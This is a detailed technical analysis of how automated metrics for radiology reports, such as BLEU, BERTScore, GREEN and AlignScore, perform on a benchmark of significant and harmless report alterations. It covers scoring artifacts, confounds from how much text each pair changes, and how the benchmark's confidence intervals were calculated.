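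A wrong severity label does the most harm to metrics that work well. Suppose a metric averages 0.40 on significant errors and 0.90 on harmless variations. If 5% of the pairs in the significant set are really harmless, its Discriminative Score becomes

0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.425,

which is slightly worse than it deserves. A metric that gives 0.90 to everything would still score 0.90. The reverse mistake, a significant error with a harmless label, would lower a good metric's Robustness Score because the metric would rightly mark that report down.

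The two pairs about images too poor to interpret, whose "significant" label the clinician rejected, could even make a weak metric look better. So much of their text has changed that a metric that counts shared words would give them low scores, and the label makes those scores look like successful detection of an error.

A failed injection affects almost every metric. In one case, a pair is labelled "significant" although the altered report is identical to the reference. Any sensible metric gives an exact copy a full score. If 5% of the significant set were such copies, a Discriminative Score of 0.40 would rise to 0.43 and one of 0.90 to 0.905, narrowing the gap between a good and a bad metric. In the harmless set, copies would make metrics look more robust than they are. Checking whether the two texts were identical would have caught this case, but checks for empty or overlong reports could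 not.

Injection can also fail less obviously. One reference report contains "no significant interval change", and the model was supposed to leave out a location. Instead, it added "in the pneumonitis", which makes the report more specific. The altered report should probably still get a high score, but that score would count against the metric.

A pair's label may be correct even when the change does not fit the intended aspect. For example, one pair meant to contain a harmless variation in negation changes only "In comparison with" to "Compared with". The Robustness Score for negation would then partly measure tolerance of ordinary rewording, which is easier than judging whether "no definite pleural effusion" means the same as "no pleural effusion". One such pair makes up a tenth of the score for an aspect with 10 pairs, as most have in the original test, but a hundredth for an aspect with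 100. The overall average would hardly change, though it might rise a little if easy rewordings replaced harder cases.

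## The two average scores and what they showed

To test a metric, Li and colleagues run it on all 400 pairs and average its scores separately for each set:

Discriminative Score = (sum of scores on the significant-error pairs) / 200

Robustness Score = (sum of scores on the insignificant-variation pairs) / 200

All scores are on a scale from 0 to 100. A lower Discriminative Score is better, although the name suggests the opposite. A high score means that the metric gave high marks to reports with serious errors.

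The calculation requires a metric that returns one number for each report, so Li and colleagues left out FineRadScore, which uses a language model to correct a report line by line.

### A small example

Suppose an invented metric scores three pairs from each set.

| Set | Change to the reference | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | "3-cm mass" becomes "8-cm mass" | 90 |
| Significant | "No pneumothorax" becomes "right pneumothorax" | 40 |
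| Significant | "Pleural effusion" becomes "pleural empyema" | 20 |
| Insignificant | "Mass" becomes "lesion" | 96 |
| Insignificant | The whole sentence is reworded | 66 |
| Insignificant | "Atelectasis" is misspelled | 93 |

The Discriminative Score is (90 + 40 + 20)/3 = 50, and the Robustness Score is (96 + 66 + 93)/3 = 85. The metric gave the wrong tumor size a score of 90 and the harmless rewording a score of 66, even though the two averages look like good results.

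The two averages can combine in four ways:

| Discriminative Score | Robustness Score | What the metric does |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Penalizes serious errors and tolerates harmless changes, as it should |
| High | High | Gives high scores to almost everything |
| Low | Low | Penalizes almost any change |
| High | Low | Penalizes harmless changes more than serious errors |

A metric that gave every report 100 would have a perfect Robustness Score and the worst possible Discriminative Score, and one that gave every report 0 would have the reverse. Each would rank first on one of the two scores despite being useless, so neither score alone is much evidence that a metric is good.

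It is also unclear how low a Discriminative Score should be. The ideal Robustness Score is 100, because a harmless change should not lower the score. But 0 may be too low for a report that describes four findings correctly and one wrongly, because a metric that gave it 0 could not rank it above a report with all five findings wrong.

### Results for nine metrics

The last column shows the Robustness Score minus the Discriminative Score, which should be well above zero.

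| Metric | Discriminative Score (lower is better) | Robustness Score (higher is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXbert-F1 | 87.68 | 90.41 | +2.73 |
| GREEN | 74.30 | 74.76 | +0.46 |
| BERTScore | 97.31 | 92.99 | −4.32 |
| AlignScore | 71.50 | 63.06 | −8.44 |
| RaTEScore | 89.20 | 76.42 | −12.78 |
| METEOR | 89.40 | 70.20 | −19.20 |
| ROUGE-L | 87.90 | 65.95 | −21.95 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 81.35 | 58.56 | −22.79 |
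| BLEU | 78.48 | 41.89 | −36.59 |

No metric comes close to the expected pattern of low scores for serious errors and high scores for harmless variations. Seven of the nine scored serious errors higher on average, partly because the harmless versions changed a larger share of the text. Only CheXbert-F1 and GREEN scored harmless variations higher on average, and GREEN's difference is tiny compared with the published confidence intervals around its two averages. Li and colleagues call it unexpected that RaTEScore's Discriminative Score exceeds its Robustness Score, but the same is true of six other metrics.

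BLEU has the third-best Discriminative Score and by far the worst Robustness Score. Its formula helps to explain both. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, BLEU usually calculates the share of matching runs of one, two, three and four words, then takes the geometric mean of the four shares. For the report that changes "Irregularly marginated 3-cm mass in the lingula" to 8 cm, this gives

(6/7 × 4/6 × 2/5 × 1/4)^(1/4) = 0.49.

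The harmless rewording "3-cm lesion with irregular margins in the lingula" shares half its words with the reference but no run of four, so one of the shares is zero and the whole score is

(4/8 × 2/7 × 1/6 × 0/5)^(1/4) = 0.

Some versions of BLEU smooth out such zeros, but the version that Li and colleagues used probably did not. It averaged exactly 0.00 on the ten harmless pairs that reword the severity of a finding. In their example, "severe cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart) becomes "moderate-to-severe cardiomegaly", and both phrases have fewer than four words.

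ROUGE-L allows gaps between matching words and METEOR accepts some synonyms, which helps raise their Robustness Scores to 65.95 and 70.20. But a wrong word in an otherwise identical report lowers either metric only slightly, so their Discriminative Scores are also high.

RadGraph-F1 requires exact matches, so it averaged only 34.16 on harmless changes of terminology, such as "lesion" for "mass". RaTEScore, which tolerates synonyms, averaged 63.80 on the same pairs. But it did not detect errors well, because it averaged 91.69 on significant negation errors even though it penalizes confusing a finding with its absence. The penalty may have had little effect because it applies to one term, while the score averages over all the terms in the report.

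CheXbert-F1 gives nearly everything a high score. It labels each observation as positive, negative, uncertain or blank, so changing a "small effusion" to a "large effusion" doesn't lower the score. Rewording usually doesn't change the labels either, so the metric's Robustness Score is high largely because the labels leave out detail.

GREEN's two average scores are nearly equal, but for different reasons. If GREEN's language model correctly found one significant error and three matched findings in every altered report, each report would score 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75, or 75 out of 100. A model that detects most of the errors could therefore produce GREEN's Discriminative Score of 74.30.

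GREEN's formula ignores harmless differences, so a report with only harmless differences and at least one matched finding should score 100. The average Robustness Score of 74.76 means that the model often counted a harmless difference as significant or found no matching findings. Li and colleagues call this score "notably low", although it is the fourth highest of the nine.

### Why a score of 90 means different things

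BERTScore has the highest Robustness Score in the table, 92.99, which Li and colleagues interpret as strong tolerance of harmless variation. But BERTScore rarely gives any text a low score, and good and bad texts get very similar scores. Scores can in theory range from −1 to 1, but BERTScore's developers, Zhang and colleagues, acknowledge in their software documentation that the range is "exceedingly small" with RoBERTa, the family of language models that includes the default for English.

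To make the numbers easier to read, Zhang and colleagues offer an optional correction. They paired up random sentences a million times, calculated the average score b of these unrelated pairs, and used it as the new zero:

rescaled score = (score − b) / (1 − b).

In an example in the software's documentation, this changes a score of 0.959 to 0.759, which implies that b is about 0.831. Two unrelated English sentences would therefore score about 83 out of 100.

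Li and colleagues ran the public versions of all the metrics with their default settings, which for BERTScore do not include the correction. Applying it to their averages gives

Discriminative Score: (97.31 − 83.1) / 16.9 = 84.1

Robustness Score: (92.99 − 83.1) / 16.9 = 58.5

After the correction, BERTScore's Robustness Score falls from the highest of the nine to about the level of RadGraph-F1. The difference between its two averages grows from −4.32 to −25.6, which would be the second worst in the table instead of the third best. The correction keeps every text in the same order, so BERTScore's apparent tolerance of harmless differences came mostly from its scale.

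Researchers in machine translation have the same difficulty. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (2024) compares the score gaps that different metrics produce between competing translation systems. One version of a metric called COMET produced gaps about five times as large as BLEU's, and another produced gaps about a fifth as large. The study warns against just rescaling all the metrics to match, because they also differ in how accurately they judge translations. It instead converts each gap into an estimate of how often human judges would agree with the metric about which system is better. By the same reasoning, the corrected figures for BERTScore show that the original ones are misleading, but they do not rank the nine metrics fairly.

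The scale also affects comparisons for a single kind of error. Li and colleagues write that GREEN does particularly well on significant omissions of description and severity. Its averages for those errors, 77.88 and 74.67, are the lowest of any metric, but both are above its overall average of 74.30, which means GREEN penalized these errors slightly less than it did on average.

Li and colleagues say they did not aim to rank the metrics in an absolute sense. The table's scores are safer to compare within a metric than between metrics, because they show whether a metric scores harmless variations higher than serious errors, but not whether one metric's 75 is better than another's 80.

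### Differences and rankings

Subtracting the Discriminative Score from the Robustness Score solves part of the problem. If a metric adds ten points to every score, both averages rise by ten and the difference stays the same. But the difference still depends on how widely the metric spreads its scores. If the invented metric above divided each score by 10 and added 90, it would give the serious errors 99, 94 and 92, and the harmless changes 99.6, 96.6 and 99.3. The averages would be 95 and 98.5, so the difference would shrink from 35 to 3.5 even though the metric still ranked the six reports in the same order.

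A standardized difference corrects for this by dividing by the typical spread of the scores within each set:

standardized difference = (Robustness Score − Discriminative Score) / pooled standard deviation.

The pooled standard deviation is about 28 for the original scores and 2.8 for the compressed ones, so the result is 1.25 in both cases. However, Li and colleagues do not report standard deviations, and a few extreme scores can distort the result. Such scores are likely with BLEU and GREEN, which both give zero when nothing matches. If a metric gives nine harmless reports 80 and a tenth 0, the average is 72, the same as if all ten had scored 72. Lu and colleagues similarly consider the original averages too sensitive to outliers.

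Another option is to ignore the size of the scores and look only at their order. This measure is the chance that a randomly chosen harmless pair outscores a randomly chosen pair with a serious error:

(wins for the harmless pair + half the ties) / (all combinations).

In the small example, there are 3 × 3 = 9 combinations. The harmless pair scores higher in all but one, where the reworded sentence scores 66 and the wrong tumor size scores 90. The result is 8/9, or 89%, with either the original or the compressed scores. A metric that cannot separate the two sets would get about 50%, and one that usually ranks them in the wrong order would get less.

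For the full test, this would mean comparing 200 × 200 = 40,000 combinations, which requires every pair's score, not just the published averages. But Lu and colleagues ran many of the same metrics on the same pairs and looked for the cutoff that best separated the two sets, and their results limit the possible answers.

The best cutoff for BLEU put only 19% of the serious errors below it and only 19% of the harmless variations above it, leaving 81% of each set on the wrong side. If one pair is drawn at random from each set, the chance that both are on the wrong side is 0.81 × 0.81, or 66%, and in all of those cases the serious error scores higher than the harmless variation. The harmless variation can therefore score higher at most 34% of the time.

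The same calculation gives a maximum of 42% for BERTScore and 49% for RadGraph-F1. These three metrics tended to rank serious errors above harmless variations in this test, regardless of their scales. For AlignScore, CheXbert-F1, GREEN and RaTEScore, the possible range includes 50%, so the cutoffs don't show which group these metrics tended to rank higher. CRIMSON, which was not among the original nine, has a figure of at least 60%, because 75% of the serious errors and 80.5% of the harmless variations were on the correct side of its cutoff.

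A ranking measure has its own drawback because it ignores how far apart the scores are. A metric that gave every harmless variation 80.1 and every serious error 80.0 would get a perfect 100%, although anyone reading its scores would think the reports equally good. A ranking measure also compares alterations of different references, which Zhao and colleagues avoided by comparing two rewrites of the same report.

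### What the overall averages hide

Li and colleagues also report both scores for 20 groups of ten pairs each. The pairs are grouped by error aspect and, for the four aspects with the most clinical impact, also by error type. Some of these scores differ greatly from the overall averages.

| Metric | Group | Discriminative Score | Robustness Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXbert-F1 | Uncertainty | 60.27 | 89.68 | +29.41 |
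| CheXbert-F1 | Location, inaccuracy | 99.89 | 95.35 | −4.54 |
| AlignScore | Location, inaccuracy | 50.94 | 88.71 | +37.77 |
| AlignScore | Location, omission | 95.01 | 83.13 | −11.88 |
| GREEN | Type of scan | 69.17 | 91.00 | +21.83 |
| GREEN | Severity, fabrication | 82.73 | 56.67 | −26.06 |

CheXbert-F1 did well on uncertainty because "uncertain" is one of its four labels. Changing a possible pneumonia to a definite one changes the label, but changing "may be" to "appears to be" usually does not. It also did fairly well on negation, with a difference of 14.61. These two kinds of error, which its labels can record, account for most of its small overall difference of 2.73 in the main table. Without them, the difference would be about 0.6. Reports that named the wrong location still scored almost full marks, so a developer whose model tends to confuse left and right could not detect the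 problem with CheXbert-F1.

AlignScore seems to miss significant omissions, a fault that is not apparent from its overall average. It separated wrong locations from harmless rewordings better than its overall difference of −8.44 would suggest, but it gave an average of 95.01 to reports that left out an important location. It was similarly lenient on significant omissions of severity (96.58), description (93.43) and comparison (88.81). This is what one would expect if the metric checks only whether the reference supports the candidate. A reference that describes fluid around the left lung still supports a report that mentions only fluid around the lung. More medical knowledge would not fix this, because the metric would also have to check whether the candidate supports the reference.

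GREEN scores serious and harmless changes differently, but its overall difference is almost zero because the difference is positive in ten of the 20 groups and negative in the other ten, which nearly cancel out. The metric was much better at judging references to the wrong type of scan than at judging invented details about severity.

In groups this small, a single odd score can move an average by up to ten points. A result is more convincing if the metric's design explains it, as with CheXbert-F1 and uncertainty, or if it recurs across several groups, as with AlignScore and omissions.

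All nine metrics scored errors of size or distance, such as changing a 3-cm mass to 8 cm, higher than their average for significant errors. BLEU, ROUGE-L, RadGraph-F1, RaTEScore and GREEN scored them higher than any other group of significant errors. Even GREEN gave these reports an average of 83.87.

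## When the two sets differ in how much text was changed

Most of the nine metrics gave higher scores to pairs with serious errors than to pairs with harmless variations, partly because of how Li and colleagues built the pairs. For serious errors, they kept much of the surrounding report in both texts so that the error would be the main difference. For harmless variations, they cut the surrounding text, sometimes leaving only the changed phrase, so that a metric would not give a high score just because two reports looked alike overall.

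Changing "mass" to "lesion" in a 40-word report leaves 39 of the 40 words matching, so a metric that counts shared words gives it 97.5 out of 100 and would seem to tolerate synonyms. If the pair contains only "A 3-cm mass" and "A 3-cm lesion", the score is 66.7, because the metric treats a synonym like any other wrong word.

However, cutting only one of the two sets creates a new problem. Suppose the significant error is a change from 3 cm to 8 cm in the same 40-word report. That is also a change of one word, so the metric treats it exactly like the synonym. The difference between its score for the harmless change and its score for the error should be zero, but it depends on which texts are cut:

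- both reports in full: 97.5 − 97.5 = 0
- both cut to three words: 66.7 − 66.7 = 0
- only the harmless pair cut: 66.7 − 97.5 = −30.8

A metric that takes no account of meaning would therefore seem to prefer serious errors.

BLEU's published scores fit this explanation. BLEU scored the serious errors higher than the harmless differences in all 20 groups of pairs, and the gap depends on the error type. The averages below cover the four main aspects, which have separate groups for each error type.

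| Error type | BLEU, significant errors | BLEU, insignificant variations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 86.9 | 27.7 | −59.2 |
| Fabrication | 84.0 | 53.6 | −30.3 |
| Omission | 74.7 | 53.4 | −21.3 |

The gap is probably widest for inaccuracies because their text pairs can be trimmed the most. When an inaccuracy replaces one phrase with another, the pair can consist of just those two phrases, which may share almost no words. A pair with an omission or a fabrication has to include some unchanged text that the words were removed from or added to.

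### A rule that requires no medical knowledge

The amount of shared text predicts the labels so well that a nonsensical rule would do well on the test. The best cutoff that Lu and colleagues found for BLEU put only 19% of each set (38 of 200 pairs) on the correct side. The opposite rule, under which a low BLEU score means that the change is harmless, is right whenever the original rule is wrong, so it would classify 81% of each set (162 pairs) correctly.

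Lu and colleagues do not report reversed rules, but the same calculation works for any of their metrics.

| Rule | Significant errors classified correctly | Insignificant variations classified correctly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 19.0% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| BLEU, reversed (calculated) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| BERTScore, reversed (calculated) | 76.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| RadGraph-F1, reversed (calculated) | 71.5% | 71.5% | 71.5% |
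| CRIMSON | 75.0% | 80.5% | 77.8% |

Reversed BLEU would have a higher average than CRIMSON, which had the highest of the 11 metrics that return a score. But with 400 pairs, the lead is too small to prove that reversed BLEU is better even on this test. It would also be an absurd way to grade reports, since it would reject an exact copy of the reference and approve a report about a different patient because the two texts have little in common.

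BLEU, BERTScore and RadGraph-F1 ranked serious errors above harmless variations on these pairs, but they might not if both sets changed a similar amount of text. Their weak results are therefore poor evidence of how they would treat an error and a rewording in two otherwise similar reports.

CRIMSON's result is harder to attribute to the difference in how much text was changed. A metric that lowers its score when the wording changes is at a disadvantage on these pairs, so much of the rewording must have had little effect on CRIMSON's scores for it to do as well as it did.

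The risk is greater for LLM judges, which are language models prompted or trained to evaluate text, because they can learn shortcuts from training data. A judge trained on pairs built like these 400 could learn to treat short texts as harmless and score well without any medical knowledge. This is unlikely with Lu and colleagues' training pairs, because the 20% limit on changes in length applied to both labels. Their best trained judge averaged 78.5%, which is also below reversed BLEU. Of the 16 results for untrained judges, from eight language models prompted in two ways each, 13 were below reversed BLEU.

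The 20% limit does not control how many words change, though. In the two training pairs about images too poor to interpret, most of the findings are rewritten in the altered report, which is labeled "significant". If such pairs are common, a judge could learn the opposite shortcut, that large changes are serious.

Lu and colleagues also tested some evaluators on 50 pairs made from Open-i, a different collection of chest X-ray reports. The averages ranged from 88% to 100%, which they attribute partly to the reports being short and simple. They give no BLEU result for these pairs, so it is unclear whether the amount of shared text also predicts their labels.

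### Changing the size of the harmless edit

A more direct way to study the problem is to keep the errors the same and vary how much the harmless version changes. *QureRadEmbed* (Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) did this to test an encoder, a model that turns each report into a list of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar two reports are. The researchers inserted an error, such as a wrong side or size, into one sentence of a report. They also made harmless versions of the same report by replacing words with synonyms, paraphrasing the whole text or condensing it. The encoder succeeds if it rates the faulty report as less similar to the original than the harmless version is. A tie earns half credit, so guessing would give 50%.

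| Harmless version | Reports | Encoder | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | Open-i | 90.7% | Not reported |
| Condensed | Open-i | 72.1% | 53.8% |
| Paraphrased | X-ray, other institutions | 53.7% | 74.3% |
| Paraphrased | CT, other institutions | 54.1% | 78.3% |
| Condensed | X-ray, other institutions | 43.6% | 36.1% |
| Condensed | CT, other institutions | 35.8% | 43.3% |

The encoder looks excellent when the harmless version changes a few words, but little better than chance when it rewords everything. Some of the drop may come from using different collections of reports, but the first two rows both use Open-i and differ by almost 19 points. Prabhu and colleagues explain that the text shared by the faulty report and the original can hide an error in one sentence, while a paraphrase changes the numbers for the whole report. For errors that swapped left and right, the encoder succeeded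 against paraphrases in less than 10% of comparisons.

GREEN handled paraphrases much better but did worse than chance on condensed reports from other institutions. Prabhu and colleagues acknowledge that condensing is not always harmless, because it can remove a normal finding that a doctor needs. They work for Qure.ai, which built the encoder, but these results are not favorable to the encoder.

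### The test of increasing severity

Li and colleagues' smaller test has the same problem. It uses four reports, each with five versions of increasing severity, so scores should fall at every step, but the average score of every metric fell, rose, fell and rose again.

| Level | Example of a change | Average scores compared with the previous level |
|---|---|---|
| 0: style only | "Should be repositioned" becomes "consideration should be given to repositioning" | – |
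| 1: minor factual error, harmless | "Mild cardiomegaly" becomes "mild enlargement of the cardiac silhouette" | Lower |
| 2: one significant error | "Right lower and left upper lobes" becomes "left lower and right middle lobes" | Higher |
| 3: several significant errors | A statement that rules out three conditions becomes three false findings | Lower |
| 4: contradiction | The report describes a catheter as badly placed after reporting its removal | Higher |

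Li and colleagues attribute both rises to the amount of text changed. The harmless errors at level 1 often involve rewording a lot of text, while the single error at level 2 changes little of the report. Likewise, the several errors at level 3 affect much of the report, but one added sentence can create a contradiction.

They interpret the two falls more favorably, as signs that metrics have some limited ability to detect severity, but add that the fall from level 2 to level 3 may also reflect how much text changed. The same could be true of the fall from level 0 to level 1. The level 1 example is hardly an error, since both phrases mean much the same, and the level 0 example arguably changes the meaning more, because it weakens a recommendation. A program that only counted changed words could produce the same pattern of falls and rises.

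Each average also covers only four reports, so the test is weak evidence about any single metric.

The much larger test in *RadSEM* replaces words with synonyms at every level, so rewording alone does not distinguish the levels. The first level keeps the meaning of the report. The second changes one abnormal finding to normal, the third changes two, and the fourth changes all of them. The fifth reverses every statement, so normal findings also become abnormal.

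BLEU did far better here than on the 400 pairs. The version that counts single words ranked 77% of all pairs of levels correctly, counting ties as half. But from the first level to the fourth, the more serious levels also have more changed sentences, which helps BLEU rank them correctly. This no longer helps at the last level, because reversing every statement brings back the disease names from the original report. BLEU scored the fully reversed report above the previous level in 65% of cases, and METEOR did so in 60%.

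The study's own metric, which breaks reports into single findings and does not match contradictory ones, ranked all five levels correctly for 81.9% of reports. The next best, RaTEScore, did so for 22.4%. The comparison favors the study's own metric because the team also built the altered reports by editing single findings.

*RadSEM* repeats Zhao and colleagues' comparison of synonym and opposite rewrites on 599 of the 847 reports. The four-word version of BLEU scored the synonym rewrite higher in 48.9% of cases, compared with 11.9% for BLEU in Zhao and colleagues' study. Leaving out some of the reports cannot explain the gap, because 11.9% of the full set is about 101 reports, while *RadSEM* found 293 in the smaller set. The two studies must have used different texts or calculated BLEU differently, so it is unclear whether BLEU tends to score opposite rewrites higher or just does no better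 than chance.

### An earlier test with similar amounts of change

A year before the 400-pair test, Dawidowicz and colleagues altered reports by hand, making serious and harmless changes of roughly the same size. They removed a sentence naming a disease in 238 cases and a general sentence, such as a record of a call to a nurse, in 119. They also replaced single words: a word for a finding's location in 187 cases, a word for its severity in 95, and an uninformative word such as "the" in 133.

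They designed this test for their own metric, VLScore, which takes the X-ray image into account. A model represents the image, the reference and the candidate as three points in a shared space, where images and texts that belong together should be close. The score depends on the area of the triangle between the points:

VLScore = 1 − (area of the triangle) / 890,

or zero if the result is negative. They chose 890 to match the largest triangle in ReXVal.

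The table shows each metric's average score for the harmless change minus its average score for the serious one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The BLEU column uses the four-word version.

| Comparison | BLEU | BERTScore | RadGraph-F1 | VLScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General sentence removed − disease sentence removed | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Uninformative word changed − location changed | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
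| Uninformative word changed − severity changed | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

BLEU's differences here are close to zero, as expected when both changes are about the same size, because BLEU measures only overlap. In Li and colleagues' test, its difference was −36.59 on a scale of 100. RadGraph-F1's difference was −22.79 in that test, but its differences here are small and positive. The two studies used different reports and different kinds of harmless change, but the contrast suggests that much of the metrics' apparent tendency to score errors higher came from how Li and colleagues built the pairs.

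VLScore has the largest difference in every row, partly because it falls more for any change. Removing a disease sentence lowered it by 0.31 and removing a general sentence lowered it by 0.16, a ratio of about two. RadGraph-F1 fell by 0.18 and 0.07, a ratio of about two and a half.

The changes to uninformative words are also a poor example of harmless variation. Dawidowicz and colleagues replaced these words with a marker that language models use for an unknown word, rather than with other ordinary words. No real report would contain this marker. It may explain why BERTScore gave these changes lower scores than a wrong location, since "left" and "right" occur in similar contexts and the marker does not fit in any ordinary text.

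They also tested very large harmless differences. They compiled a standard normal report from common sentences and compared it with 207 reports on patients who also had no abnormal findings. Each pair conveys the same clinical message in different words. BLEU averaged 0.15, RadGraph-F1 0.23, BERTScore 0.51 and VLScore 0.85.

Both columns below subtract the same average score for a wrong location from these averages, which shows how much the choice of harmless changes matters.

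| Metric | Harmless change: one uninformative word | Harmless change: a differently worded normal report |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.95 − 0.95 = 0.00 | 0.15 − 0.95 = −0.80 |
| BERTScore | 0.97 − 0.99 = −0.02 | 0.51 − 0.99 = −0.48 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 0.97 − 0.93 = 0.04 | 0.23 − 0.93 = −0.70 |
| VLScore | 0.91 − 0.72 = 0.19 | 0.85 − 0.72 = 0.13 |

From the first column, a researcher would conclude that BLEU cannot distinguish a serious change from a harmless one, while the second would suggest that it strongly favors the serious one. Only VLScore has similar results in both columns, which is better evidence for it than its lead in the previous table.

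### What a well-matched test would hold equal

Large harmless differences belong in a test, because two radiologists can describe the same image in very different words. The difficulty arises when they appear in only one of the two sets. A better test would give both sets the same mix of small and large changes. For the reference "Irregularly marginated 3-cm mass in the lingula", that could mean four versions:

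| | Size correct | Size wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same wording | "Irregularly marginated 30-mm mass in the lingula" | "Irregularly marginated 8-cm mass in the lingula" |
| Reworded | "30-mm mass with irregular margins in the lingula" | "8-cm mass with irregular margins in the lingula" |

The two versions in each row differ only in the stated size, so a metric that just counts matching words must give them the same score. Any difference in score within a row must come from how the metric handles "30-mm" and "8-cm". Comparing the rows shows how much the metric lowers the score for rewording.

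The versions in each row have the same length, number of words changed, position of the change and error type. Each of these can affect a score on its own.

The position of a changed word matters because some metrics compare runs of words. Changing "3-cm" to "8-cm" in the seven-word reference report leaves one run of four words intact ("mass in the lingula"), and the BLEU score is 0.49. The harmless version also changes only one word, replacing the next word, "mass", with "lesion". All four of the report's four-word runs include "mass", so none remains intact, and the BLEU score without smoothing is 0.

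AlignScore detects some wrong locations but tends to miss omissions, so it would look worse if the significant set contained more omissions than the insignificant one. Li and colleagues did balance error types for their four main aspects.

The same care helps when developers make training data. Prabhu and colleagues wanted their encoder to distinguish left from right, but it could often answer correctly by detecting that two findings were in different lobes. They removed this shortcut by adding 81,000 examples that changed the side but kept the height in the lung the same.

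Not every error is easy to match with a harmless edit of similar size. For example, removing "no" from "no pneumothorax" reverses the finding, and few harmless edits to that phrase change only one word. Researchers could still record how many words change in each pair and compare only pairs with similar counts. They could then use BLEU to check the matching. If the two sets are well matched, BLEU scores should classify about half of the pairs correctly, whether low scores are taken to indicate errors or harmless differences.

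## What the confidence intervals do and do not show

The 400 pairs are a small sample of the altered reports the test could have used. Another 400 made in the same way would give every metric slightly different averages. Li and colleagues therefore publish a 95% confidence interval for each average, such as 65.06 to 77.93 for AlignScore's Discriminative Score of 71.50. They don't explain how they calculated the intervals, but their tables contain enough numbers to work it out.

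### What 95% means

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the usual calculation for tests of language models:

standard error = (standard deviation of the scores) / √(number of scores)

95% interval = average ± 1.96 × standard error

Suppose 200 scores average 71.5 with a standard deviation of 25. The standard error is 25/√200 = 1.77, and the interval runs from 68.0 to 75.0.

If researchers repeated the test many times with new pairs and calculated a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average over all the pairs they could have drawn. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common mistakes, explains that this holds only if all the assumptions behind the calculation are correct. A single published interval doesn't have a 95% chance of containing the true average, because, as the guide also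 explains, it either contains it or does not. Misreadings are common even among people with advanced statistical training, according to *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies.

One assumption behind the confidence intervals is that the scores are independent draws from some larger population. It isn't obvious what that population is for the 400 pairs.

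### What the published intervals measure

For significant errors, AlignScore's averages for the 20 groups of ten pairs, here called categories, range from 49.94 to 96.58, with a mean of 71.50 and a standard deviation of 14.69. Treating them as 20 scores gives

1.96 × 14.69/√20 = 6.44,

and 71.50 ± 6.44 is the published interval, to within 0.01. The same calculation reproduces the intervals for the Discriminative Scores of GREEN and CheXbert-F1. The intervals therefore reflect how much a metric's average varies from one category to another, and the number of scores in the formula is 20, not 200.

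Li and colleagues chose the 20 categories deliberately, so it is hard to say what the 95% in the confidence interval refers to. If they had drawn the categories at random from a long list of possible ones, the interval would show how far the average might move with other kinds of error in the test.

If the 20 categories are fixed, the differences between them are not a source of uncertainty. AlignScore scored omitted locations far higher than wrong ones, and a new test with the same categories would probably find a similar gap. Only the pairs within each category would change. Li and colleagues do not publish the scores for single pairs, but if these had a standard deviation of 20 within each category, the interval would be

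71.50 ± 1.96 × 20/√200 = 71.50 ± 2.8,

less than half as wide as the published one.

With 100 pairs in each category instead of ten, the interval for fixed categories would shrink from ±2.8 to ±0.9. The published interval would shrink only from ±6.4 to about ±5.9, because the test would still have 20 categories.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards agency, similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. It recommends that evaluators state which they mean. The first is less uncertain because the questions are fixed. There is no uncertainty at all for a metric such as BLEU, which always gives the same pair the same score. BLEU's average on these 200 significant errors is exactly 78.48, and an interval is needed only for conclusions about other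 pairs.

The published intervals are slightly too narrow, even for conclusions about other categories. They use a multiplier of 1.96, which is meant for large samples. For 20 scores, statisticians normally use 2.09, which would widen AlignScore's interval to 64.6–78.4.

### The interval for the difference

Whether a metric separates the two sets depends on the Robustness Score minus the Discriminative Score, and Li and colleagues give no interval for this difference. If the two sets are independent, one can be calculated from the published intervals:

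half-width for the difference = √(half-width₁² + half-width₂²)

GREEN's confidence intervals are ±3.40 points for its Discriminative Score and ±4.17 points for its Robustness Score. The interval for the difference of +0.46 therefore has a half-width of √(3.40² + 4.17²) = 5.4 and runs from −4.9 to 5.8.

| Metric | Difference | 95% interval (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| CheXbert-F1 | +2.73 | −2.8 to 8.3 |
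| GREEN | +0.46 | −4.9 to 5.8 |
| BERTScore | −4.32 | −5.7 to −2.9 |
| AlignScore | −8.44 | −19.8 to 2.9 |
| RaTEScore | −12.78 | −17.4 to −8.2 |
| METEOR | −19.20 | −27.1 to −11.3 |
| ROUGE-L | −21.95 | −29.3 to −14.6 |
| RadGraph-F1 | −22.79 | −30.8 to −14.8 |
| BLEU | −36.59 | −44.9 to −28.2 |

CheXbert-F1 and GREEN are the only metrics with a positive difference, but their intervals include zero, so the test is not good evidence that either metric distinguishes serious errors from harmless differences overall. AlignScore's interval also includes zero, so its apparent tendency to score serious errors more favorably than harmless differences could be due to which categories the test happens to contain.

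The other six intervals lie entirely below zero, but that doesn't prove that these metrics generally score text with serious errors better than text with harmless differences. An interval accounts only for chance in which pairs the test included. It doesn't account for wrong labels, or for Li and colleagues cutting the surrounding text in only one of the two sets. Adding more pairs made in the same way would narrow BLEU's interval, but the difference would still be misleading.

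#### Matching the categories

The calculation above ignores the fact that both sets have the same 20 categories. A metric that scores serious errors of terminology low may also score harmless changes of terminology low, and subtracting one from the other removes what they have in common. Miller recommends this kind of paired analysis for comparing two models on the same questions, with the formula

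SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂),

where SE is a standard error and r is the correlation between the two lists of scores. The higher the correlation, the narrower the interval. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends pairing in general, because it makes a comparison more precise without any new data.

For CheXbert-F1, the correlation between the two lists of category averages is about 0.70, and pairing narrows the interval to −0.9 to 6.3. For GREEN, the correlation is only 0.07, so the interval hardly changes (−4.7 to 5.6). AlignScore's interval becomes −18.4 to 1.5. All three intervals still include zero.

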